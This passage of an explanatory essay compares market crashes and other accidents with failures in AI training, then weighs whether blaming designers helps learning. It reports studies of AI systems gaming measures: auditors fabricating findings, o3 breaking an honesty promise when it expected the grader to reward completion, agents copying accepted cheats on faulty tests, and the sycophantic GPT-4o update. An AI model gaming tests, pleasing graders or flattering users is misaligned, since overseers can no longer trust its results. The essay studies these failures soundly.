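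This was a prudent decision for one firm, but in the flash crash many firms withdrew at the same time for a similar reason. The New York Stock Exchange's direct data feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late, but for several shares its public feed ran more than 20 seconds late on average. Many trading programs compared the two to check their data, found a mismatch, and stopped trading. Regulators thought these pauses had not played a dominant role, though Min and Borch point to later research that disputes this. Stop-loss orders can do similar damage because they stay hidden until the price reaches them, so nobody can see how many more a falling price will trigger.

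Checking a model against a rival's can also spread an error. *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance* (Beunza and Stark, 2009) reports on traders the two sociologists observed at an investment bank, who bet on whether mergers would go through. They compared their own estimates with the probability implied by the share price. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if its merger succeeds and $80 if it fails. A price of $96 then implies an 80 percent chance of success, which reassures a trader whose own model gives 85 percent. If the price were $90, which implies 50 percent, the same trader would look for whatever they had missed.

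Checking a model against the market price is useful as long as rival traders know different things. In June 2001 the European Commission opposed General Electric's merger with Honeywell, and professional traders who had expected it to succeed lost a combined $2.8 billion. Beunza and Stark argue that when enough traders overlook the same obstacle, they all take reassurance from the price and increase their bets. The traders had doubted their models and checked them, but the check was not independent because the price reflected the bets of rivals who had missed the same obstacle.

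Min and Borch want rules for the whole market as well as careful firms. For example, regulators could require market makers to stay in the market when trading becomes difficult. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement obliged derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Min and Borch acknowledge that a requirement to stay conflicts with kill switches, because a firm that has lost track of what its own programs are doing should be free to stop them.

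Perrow himself objected when other scholars called the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident. He blamed human actions, including wrongdoing by financiers. His objection matters because almost any large financial firm can present a loss as inevitable by describing its market as complex and tightly coupled. But people who lied about loans or knowingly gamed ratings could have stopped. The objection is much weaker for the events of October 2014, because officials reported no wrongdoing that would explain them.

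### Goodhart's law

A single optimizer can also do harm if it optimizes an imperfect measure strongly enough. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a reliable statistical relationship tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

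Suppose a company generates many versions of a program, scores them with an automatic test, and keeps the one with the highest score. One version in 1,000 does no useful work but gets the top score by exploiting a gap in the test.

| Versions tried | Chance of selecting one that exploits the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

The test is the same in every row. Someone who tried it on ten versions would probably have concluded that it worked, and it does work for a search of that size. Jorion's complaint about LTCM's risk table was similar, because a harder search for safe portfolios finds more that look safe only because of errors in the table.

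AI researchers call this reward hacking when a model scores well on a training or test measure by means its designers did not intend. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models as auditors to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. They first rewarded the auditors for how concerning their findings were, then tried a simple reward on models in which they had planted a hidden behavior. Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

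Rosu and Wang realized they had chosen a bad measure and replaced it before anyone relied on the auditors. They had a judge compare pairs of investigations instead, which was harder to exploit. They also found that they had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare. The final auditor, a version of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

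### Models that side with their grader

A problem is harder to notice when a model behaves well in training for the wrong reason. A model that does what its developers want acts the same as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the developer or users preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

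They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
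|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the earlier copy's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the later copy's odds by 68. The later copy had broken the promise at nearly the same high rate before reading any of the documents, so most of the gap came from it becoming more honest when it thought honesty would score well. Its honesty therefore seems to depend on whether it expects honesty to be rewarded.

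The sensitivity to graders also tended to rise during training across 14 sets of coding tasks, although by different amounts. The results apply to those tasks and to a model that had not received safety training. Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that the documents differed in some other way that favored one side. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The tendency may therefore depend on how a company trains its models and for how long.

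Reward-seeking can arise without any defect. Even if the grader scores every training answer correctly and training reinforces the right answers, the model may still learn to seek high scores instead of doing what the developer intended. The harm appears later, when a grader makes mistakes or is absent.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during such training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, developed it. They hope that measurements will help settle a discussion that has relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

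*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches a similar question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If a behavior becomes more common in proportion to its reward, and nothing else alters it, the equation reduces to

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at coding problems. In 30 of them it begins by guessing what the grader will check, and 18 of those pass. Of the other 70, 28 pass. The covariance between guessing and reward is 0.18 − 0.30 × 0.46 = 0.042, and dividing by the average reward of 0.46 gives 0.09. If the next round reproduces the successful attempts in proportion, the share that begins with a guess rises by that amount, from 30 to 39 percent, and after ten such rounds it reaches 96 percent. The share grows because guessing is more common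 in attempts that pass, even though nobody rewarded it directly and it might not have helped.

One of the paper's experiments trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps. The measured features were in a layer that the training could not alter, so any change in their average had to come from selection among the answers. The equation predicted the changes accurately.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a trick that suits one kind of problem only when that kind comes up, whereas guessing what the grader wants can earn reward on every kind. If this is right, developers who vary the training to make a model more reliable could also make it more attentive to graders.

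### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behavior can also spread between AI agents after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and its instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

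In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats then cheated too, because they had seen a method that worked on the test. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

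Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds.

Some of the results are less alarming. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't establish how often one would appear in ordinary use.

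The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case that nobody set up deliberately. An agent working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. Copying may not explain all such cases. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents that found one another's messages in another incident may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

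Strictly speaking, Vaid's experiments involved defects, because the test was faulty and the agents that cheated broke an explicit rule. If either the test or those agents had met their specifications, there would have been no cheating to copy. But the interaction between agents greatly increased the harm, and a developer who tested agents only one at a time would have measured 7 percent instead of 94 percent.

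### How far markets are a guide

Markets and groups of AI agents are both vulnerable because one participant's output becomes the input of many others. A trader reacts to prices that other traders' sales have moved, and an agent reacts to a record of what other agents have submitted. The problem is worse when participants are similar, since funds with the same holdings suffer from the same sale, and copies of one model are likely to find the same cheat attractive. Safeguards can also backfire in both, even when they give each participant useful information, as did the mismatch that made trading firms pause in 2010 and the record in Vaid's experiments that labeled a cheat as rejected.

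The mechanisms differ, though. In the leverage example, one fund's sale takes money from another whether or not the second fund's managers notice. An agent that learns of a cheat isn't forced to use it, as the behavior of Claude Opus 5.5 demonstrates. Market declines also have a natural limit, because low prices eventually attract buyers. Cheating has no obvious equivalent unless somebody supplies one, such as honest agents that post warnings.

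Markets and teams of agents differ most in how much control anyone has over them. Thousands of separate firms trade in a market, and none can inspect the others' positions or order them to stop. A company that runs a team of agents can usually read every message, delete a bad entry from the record, replace the model or shut the team down. It can also run the team again with one detail changed, as Vaid did, whereas Khandani and Lo could only simulate August 2007 from the outside. Agents will resemble a market more closely if those from many companies deal with one another, because no company will then have that control.

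Training a single model is even less like a market. One developer chooses the grader, the tasks and when to stop, whereas nobody had that much power over the American stock market in 1987.

### If somebody chose the objective, is it a design failure?

One objection is that people choose the objectives that optimizers pursue. People wrote the rule that portfolio insurers should sell as prices fell, and people built the graders that o3 learned to satisfy. On this view, every dynamic failure is a design failure, and blaming interaction only protects the designers.

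The objection is often right about causes, since a different rule or grader might well have prevented the harm. But blame also requires a fault, which depends on what the designers chose and what they could have foreseen and tested.

| Case | What designers chose | What they could have foreseen | What they could have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | To sell as prices fell | That many sellers might find few buyers | Their own program, but not everyone's at once |
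| Share-picking funds, 2007 | Their signals and leverage | Crowded trades, after 1998 | A rival's sudden sale, but only by guessing its size |
| o3's reward-seeking | The grader and the tasks | That a model might learn to please its grader | Saved copies during training, once a method existed |
| The AI auditors | The scoring rule | Exaggerated findings | The auditors' reports, which they did check |

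The designers of portfolio insurance did not choose how many investors would adopt their rule, but the danger was foreseeable. In August 1987, two months before the crash, the economist Sanford Grossman argued in a working paper that such strategies hid how many investors planned to sell, so others could not prepare to buy. A seller of portfolio insurance who ignored this risk deserves some blame. But neither the designers nor their clients could have measured the total planned selling by testing their own programs. Exchanges and regulators were in a better position to collect that information. They also design the market by writing its rules, so any blame for bad design applies to them at least as much as to the designers of portfolio insurance.

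The case is much stronger against AI developers, who control most of the process and can test it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a model called Beam forecast which behaviors would spread during reinforcement learning. They combined how common each behavior was beforehand with how much the reward favored it, which worked better than using prior frequency alone. A developer who can make such a forecast but doesn't has less excuse for being surprised. However, such a forecast only covers behaviors that somebody has thought of and looked for.

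What designers can foresee also changes over time. The Millennium Bridge's engineers followed the building codes, which did not cover the sideways push of a crowd. Yozo Fujino and colleagues had described the effect on another footbridge in 1993. After the bridge closed, the engineers measured the effect, published their results and fitted dampers to absorb the movement. Anyone who built a similar footbridge afterwards without checking for the effect would have been much more clearly at fault.

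## Does blaming designers help or hinder learning?

After London's Millennium Bridge swayed, its engineers measured the effect and published what they had learned. When an employee at AXA Rosenberg found an error in the firm's risk model, its co-founder told colleagues to keep quiet. People who want to hold designers to blame for disasters hope that doing so will encourage more of them to investigate failures and publish the findings, but critics fear it will lead more of them to hide errors.

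There is some evidence that blame helps learning and some that it hinders it. Penalizing firms that neglect known precautions seems to improve safety, while punishing individuals for honest mistakes tends to make people hide them. But nearly all the research is on nurses, doctors, pilots and builders, and hardly any is on people who design automated systems.

### The case for blame

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a flaw in a program, that is often the firm that wrote it. Knight Capital could have found its broken share counter with one test, but its customers had no way to look for it. Software makers mostly escape this liability. They disclaim it in contracts that users have to accept, and lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a developer owes, according to Hyperdimensional's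 *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

Blaming designers also stops them from using the computer or inevitable bugs as an excuse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helped to cause the death but intended nothing. She also objected to treating bugs as natural hazards that nobody can prevent. Cooper and colleagues point out that a new debugging tool can turn an unavoidable bug into a careless one. A profession that never blames anyone for bugs has less reason to adopt such a tool.

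Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes the excuse more plausible. In their example, developers expect a system for detecting skin cancer to be right 94 percent of the time, so they accept some wrong diagnoses. But if its accuracy drops well below 94 percent in use, the developers may call that a bug too, when it actually dropped because they did not prepare the system for the patients it would be used on.

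The threat of a lawsuit can reveal information that an organisation would rather keep private or has never collected. The law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people who worked on risk and safety in American hospitals for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). Many used lawsuits to find weaknesses that their own reporting systems had missed.

Victims want answers as well as money. For *Why Do People Sue Doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips questioned 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action. Their reasons included wanting an explanation, wanting to hold staff or the organisation accountable, and wanting to prevent the same thing from happening to someone else. An inquiry that declines to say who was at fault may leave the wish for accountability unmet, however good its technical work.

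### The case against blame

Nissenbaum feared that people who blamed the computer would stop asking what humans had done. People can also stop looking for other causes once they have blamed a human. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on data from one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. American prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the aircraft, with misleading regulators about the software. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Indonesian investigators had listed nine contributing factors for the first crash alone, including the reliance on a single sensor, and most had little to do with the charges against him.

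An investigator who stops looking for causes after finding a person at fault will probably recommend correcting that person. *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (Lea, 2025) reviewed research on the recommendations that follow medical accidents and found that they tended to target individuals' behaviour more than weaknesses in the system. Fixes that target a machine can also be too narrow, as Knight's were after its test-data error in 2011.

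Two further objections to blaming designers are that people hide errors they expect to suffer for, and that nobody looks closely at interactions that no one designed. Researchers have studied the first problem a lot and the second very little.

### Hidden errors in hospitals

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. Medical investigators counted drug errors for six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit.

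Units with better-rated managers had more errors. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days and correlated at 0.74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

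Edmondson concluded that the open units were more willing to report errors, and did not necessarily make more of them. The correlation with coaching supports her. It was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but for those that the chart reviewers also found it was 0.31, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight units. She acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected.

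This creates a trap for anyone who judges a punishment by counting reports afterwards. Suppose a hospital starts disciplining staff for mistakes, and the threat really does make them more careful:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 80 |
| Share that staff report | 60% | 30% |
| Errors reported | 60 | 24 |
| Errors hidden | 40 | 56 |

Managers would see reported errors fall by 60 percent, three times the true improvement, while hidden errors, which teach them nothing, would rise from 40 to 56. Whether the hospital is safer depends on how much it was learning from the reports.

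People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. At LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, nurses' ordinary incident reports revealed 9 moderate or severe drug reactions and similar events in 18 months, according to Relias Media's *Quality Talk*. A system that spared them the paperwork turned up 91. A computer that searched records for warning signs, such as the use of an antidote, led staff to 731. Less paperwork brought ten times as many reports, but most events still went unreported. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says that the wish to look good or win promotion also keeps groups quiet, and a promise of immunity doesn't change that.

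Investigators depend less on confessions from designers than from nurses, because code and its revision history survive. They can often find a defect even if nobody admits to it, as the SEC did at Knight. But the history seldom records why an engineer thought a change was safe, so investigators still need the engineer to explain their reasoning.

### How an accident report shapes the remedy

How an investigator writes up an accident affects what readers want to do about it. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same event and asked for three preventive actions. A fitter had knocked a tool off a bolt, and the tool fell 16 metres without hurting anyone.

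The first version was the real report, a single story that focused on what the workers had failed to do, such as attaching a lanyard to the tool. The second version listed the strengths and weaknesses of the briefing, staff, equipment, workplace and task. The third version contained a separate account from each person involved, and the accounts did not have to agree.

| Version | Proposals aimed at people | Proposals to punish someone |
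|---|---|---|
| Single story | 27 of 98 | 4 |
| Analysis of the system | 8 of 100 | 0 |
| Separate accounts | 5 of 97 | 0 |

One reader of the first version wanted the "immediate dismissal" of the crew, but nearly three-quarters of the proposals from that version's readers were about equipment, procedures or working conditions.

The experiment can't show that wording alone made the difference, because the second and third versions also contained facts that the first left out. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledged this, and argued that a report's style determines which facts its writer thinks worth including. The statistical test also treated every proposal as independent, although each reader made about three. More than half of the 27 were remarks about what the workers should have done, which are hardly remedies. Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote the paper, is also a leading advocate of the kind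 of report that did well.

A NASA presentation on language in accident reports quotes a guide that told investigators to write causes "in the active voice, clearly identifying the actor(s)". This is good advice for clear prose, but it makes a feedback loop awkward to describe.

Refusing to blame anyone can be just as unhelpful. *The Unintended Consequences of No Blame Ideology for Incident Investigation* draws on 34 simulated interviews about accidents in American construction. Investigators who treated "no blame" as dogma shifted the blame onto objects and paperwork, much as someone investigating a software failure might blame a glitch, and they learned little about what people had done or why.

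### What aviation protects, and what it doesn't

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learned by setting blame aside. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots.

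In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine or suspend the pilot for it, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received well over a million reports.

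Denmark provides better evidence of what protection does, because its law changed at a definite moment. In 2001 its parliament made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment, except in cases of gross negligence. Danish air traffic control received about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in the system's first year. The law also made it an offence not to report incidents, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone.

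American law also separates learning from compensation after a crash. No part of an NTSB accident report may serve as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Courts do admit NTSB investigators' factual reports, so victims can use the facts the agency found but not its opinion about the probable cause. This separation matters for designers because the NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers to help explain how an aircraft works, though it doesn't allow the parties' lawyers to take part. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned in a study of the NTSB that manufacturers facing lawsuits still had a strong interest in steering the findings.

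Aviation therefore kept lawsuits but separated safety inquiries from them. Better engines, navigation, simulators and collision warnings also made flying much safer over the same decades, and nobody has isolated how much of the improvement came from confidential reports.

A 1994 law protects makers of small American aircraft from most lawsuits once a plane is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that planes became less likely to have an accident when they passed that age. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This is a reason not to put all the responsibility on designers when operators can also prevent accidents. It is poor evidence that liability has no effect on design, because the makers had designed those planes at least 18 years earlier.

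### Do sanctions make anyone safer?

In medicine, the answer is disputed. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) and found that most reported no association between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable hospital injuries became more common in five states after they limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. This suggests that liability had been deterring some carelessness, though taken together with the other studies, it doesn't suggest a large effect.

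It is also not clear that liability is the reason doctors stay quiet about errors. In a study published in 2006, Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and in Canada, where patients sue much less often. Of these doctors, 98 percent said that serious errors should be disclosed to patients, but only 58 percent had ever disclosed one. Doctors' estimates of the chance of a lawsuit were not associated with their support for disclosure. Most doctors thought disclosing a serious error would be very difficult, and shame may be as much a reason for this as fear of a lawsuit.

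The University of Michigan's hospitals tried admitting errors promptly and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts, and that claims were settled faster. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. The programme still shows that a hospital can disclose errors and accept liability without a surge in lawsuits.

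The clearest evidence that sanctions work comes from workplace safety. California's regulator chose some high-risk workplaces at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected sites and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors could impose fines but also pointed out hazards, so their advice may have helped as well as the threat of fines.

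Publicity can extend the effect to firms that nobody inspects. From 2009, the federal regulator issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above and just below this cutoff. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

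These sanctions were imposed on firms for breaking published rules, often before anyone was hurt. They are much more like the SEC's case against Knight for its missing limits than an attempt to find and blame the programmer who moved the counter. Every competitor could learn what to check from a press release about a missing saw guard, and this worked because the precaution was already known.

### Just culture

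"Just culture" is an attempt to keep the threat of punishment without discouraging people from reporting errors. The psychologist James Reason described it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) as a climate in which people feel safe reporting their errors but also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. He thought workers themselves would see a blanket amnesty as unjust, since most of them know a dangerous colleague.

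Reason proposed questions for finding that line. Did the person intend harm? Were they drunk or drugged? Did they knowingly break a safety rule, and if so, could people follow that rule in practice? Would a colleague with similar training have done the same in the circumstances? If so, punishing the person will not prevent a repetition. David Marx, an engineer who adapted the idea for hospitals, advised managers to console people who slip, coach those who have drifted into risky habits, and punish those who consciously take an unjustifiable risk.

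Some of the finance cases are easy to judge using these questions. Barr Rosenberg is to blame because he ordered the cover-up at his firm. The Knight engineer who moved the counter without retesting the old program is harder to judge. If other engineers at the firm routinely skipped such tests, the answer to Reason's last question would suggest that the firm's habits were at fault.

Asking whether a peer would have done the same doesn't work well when a whole profession makes the same mistake. Almost any modeller at a bank in 2005 would have used the Gaussian copula, so by this test none of them is to blame. That is probably fair, but a reviewer who stops there won't learn why they all used it.

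Dekker is closely associated with just culture, but he doubts that the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct exists before somebody draws it. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argued that the important question is who has the power to draw it. That is usually a manager, who may have set the deadline or cut the budget that made the error likely. The manager also knows how things turned out, which makes a slip look more like recklessness. Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which starts by asking who has been hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it.

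The evidence for these ideas is thin given how popular they are, and critics complain that advocates have rarely tested them. Mersey Care, a health service trust in Liverpool, adopted the restorative approach. A 2019 study that Dekker co-wrote estimated that this saved the trust about 1 percent of its costs, partly through fewer suspensions, but did not establish that patients became safer. *Cultivating a ‘just’ culture in construction industry to improve Health and Safety* (Duryan, Xu and Smyth, 2021) treats aviation's move from a "blame" to a "just" culture as a model for British builders. But airlines also had confidential reports, independent investigators and legal protection, which a building firm does not get by copying only the vocabulary.

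### Can liability work in algorithmic markets?

Even perfectly fair judgments of fault might not make automated markets safer. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that each of the three usual legal standards fits these markets badly.

The first standard requires intent. It covers obvious manipulation, such as when the broker Trillium placed false orders 46,000 times. It does not cover programs that disrupt the market while following an ordinary strategy. Citadel, a large trading firm, once sent about 65,000 orders for shares in a casino company in under a minute and cancelled every one. Regulators accepted that the orders in its case were a mistake.

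Under negligence, the second standard, a firm is liable only if it was careless. Yadav points out that designers have to write their programs before the trading day and guess what other programs will do, so some errors will occur however careful they are. Because programs react to one another within fractions of a second, a small and reasonable risk for one firm can cause enormous damage to others, for which nobody is liable.

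Strict liability, the third, would make the firm pay whether or not it was careless, but the firm may not have enough money. Suppose a firm with $100 million of capital can earn an extra $3 million a year from an aggressive strategy that has a 1 percent chance each year of costing other people $1 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, which is more than the firm gains, so the strategy is bad for society.

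| Rule | Firm's expected payment per year | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, and it meant no harm | $0 | $3 million |
| Negligence, and it took reasonable care | $0 | $3 million |
| Strict liability, up to its $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The strategy is profitable under every rule. Yadav adds that if a freak accident could ruin even a cautious firm, a firm may as well take the risks that earn more.

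Her remedy is to make exchanges pay part of the damage when a trader can't. In the example, an exchange would bear up to $9 million a year in expected losses, and it could watch the firm, charge it more or refuse its business. She also suggests slowing trading by fractions of a second to give exchanges a better chance of containing an error. She later proposed a common compensation fund modelled on American deposit insurance. According to Markets Media, a payout would come first from the reserve of the exchange where the problem arose and then from the other exchanges' reserves, which would give exchanges a reason to monitor one another.

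In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, Fletcher (2021) agrees that the present law deters too little, but proposes dropping the intent requirement and looking at the resulting harm instead. This would make cases like Citadel's easier to bring. It would not help much with a crash produced by many programs, because someone would still have to decide who caused the harm. Yadav notes that officials could not settle on one culprit even for the flash crash.

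Her plan also has problems. American courts generally protect exchanges from damages suits over how they police their members, so lawmakers would probably have to change the law first. Deposit insurance is also known to make insured people less careful, and a trader who knows that a fund will compensate victims may likewise worry less about harming people.

Yadav is also too pessimistic about ordinary defects. The market access rule that Knight broke is the kind of negligence rule she doubts, but Knight could have followed it without predicting what other programs would do. Her argument is much stronger for the flash crash.

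### Defects and dynamic failures

When a defect causes a disaster, there is at least something definite to blame, and a firm that expects to pay for defects has reason to test for them. Evidence from workplaces favours penalising firms for missing precautions, while evidence from hospitals and aviation favours protecting individuals who come forward. These policies are compatible, as Denmark shows by giving immunity to people who report and penalising silence. Punishing an individual designer looks likely to help others learn only in cases of concealment, because Rosenberg's silence deprived clients of months in which they could have protected themselves.

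Blame is much less useful in a dynamic failure, because the threat of it can't make a designer test for an interaction that appears only when other people's programs are running. The most useful remedies after the flash crash were changes to the market's rules.

Blame could even make such failures more likely. The safest defence against a charge of carelessness is to have done what everyone else did. A bank that lost money using the standard formula could point to many others that had used it, while a bank that lost money using its own formula would have had to justify that choice. If courts and regulators judge care by common practice, they reward firms for becoming more alike, which makes those firms more likely to fail together.

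A court can hold a firm liable even when it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932 an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The same reasoning could apply to a dynamic failure once somebody has documented the danger and a way to reduce it. A firm that sold portfolio insurance without considering how many others were selling it would have had a weaker defence after October 1987 than before.

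Separating a duty to explain from the threat of punishment also helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on liability neglects other useful kinds of responsibility, such as being answerable for what one has made. The designer of a sell program can owe the public an explanation of how the program set its pace, even if the designer did nothing wrong. After the flash crash, outsiders could not tell whether investigators had asked the engineers at Barclays for such an explanation.

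### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared inquiries that blamed designers with similar inquiries that did not, and then followed what each industry learned. Such a study would be difficult because investigators tend to blame designers when the design was plainly bad, and plainly bad designs are also the easiest to fix, so blame would look more effective than it was. Large disasters are also too rare for researchers to measure how often they recur. Lea found no agreement even on how to judge whether a recommendation is good.

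Researchers could run a smaller experiment by repeating the test by Heraghty and colleagues with engineers as readers and an automated failure as the subject. Half the engineers could read about a defect like Knight's and half about a feedback loop like the flash crash. Within each half, the reports would give the same facts and differ only in whether they named the designer as the person at fault. If blame narrows the search, as its critics believe, engineers whose report named the designer should propose fewer changes outside that designer's program. The difference should matter most for the feedback loop, where the program was working.

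## How do AI developers and regulators explain AI incidents today?

People usually have to rely on the company that built an AI system to explain why it misbehaved. Some companies give detailed explanations and admit bad decisions. But the company chooses what evidence to release, and it often both designed and deployed the system, so it has the most to lose from the answer.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

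On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but praised the fuller account OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

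When OpenAI trains an update by reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals. These may reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to the model's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

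OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had, so this illustration of the problem uses invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Two separate changes to the training each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to users' ratings.

| Changes included | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
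|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Either one alone | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

If *w* is the weight on approval, the flattering answer leads the candid one by 0.6*w* − 0.2, so it wins once *w* exceeds one third. An engineer who tested either change alone would find that training still favoured candour. The candid answer's lead would have shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08, but only someone measuring flattery would have noticed.

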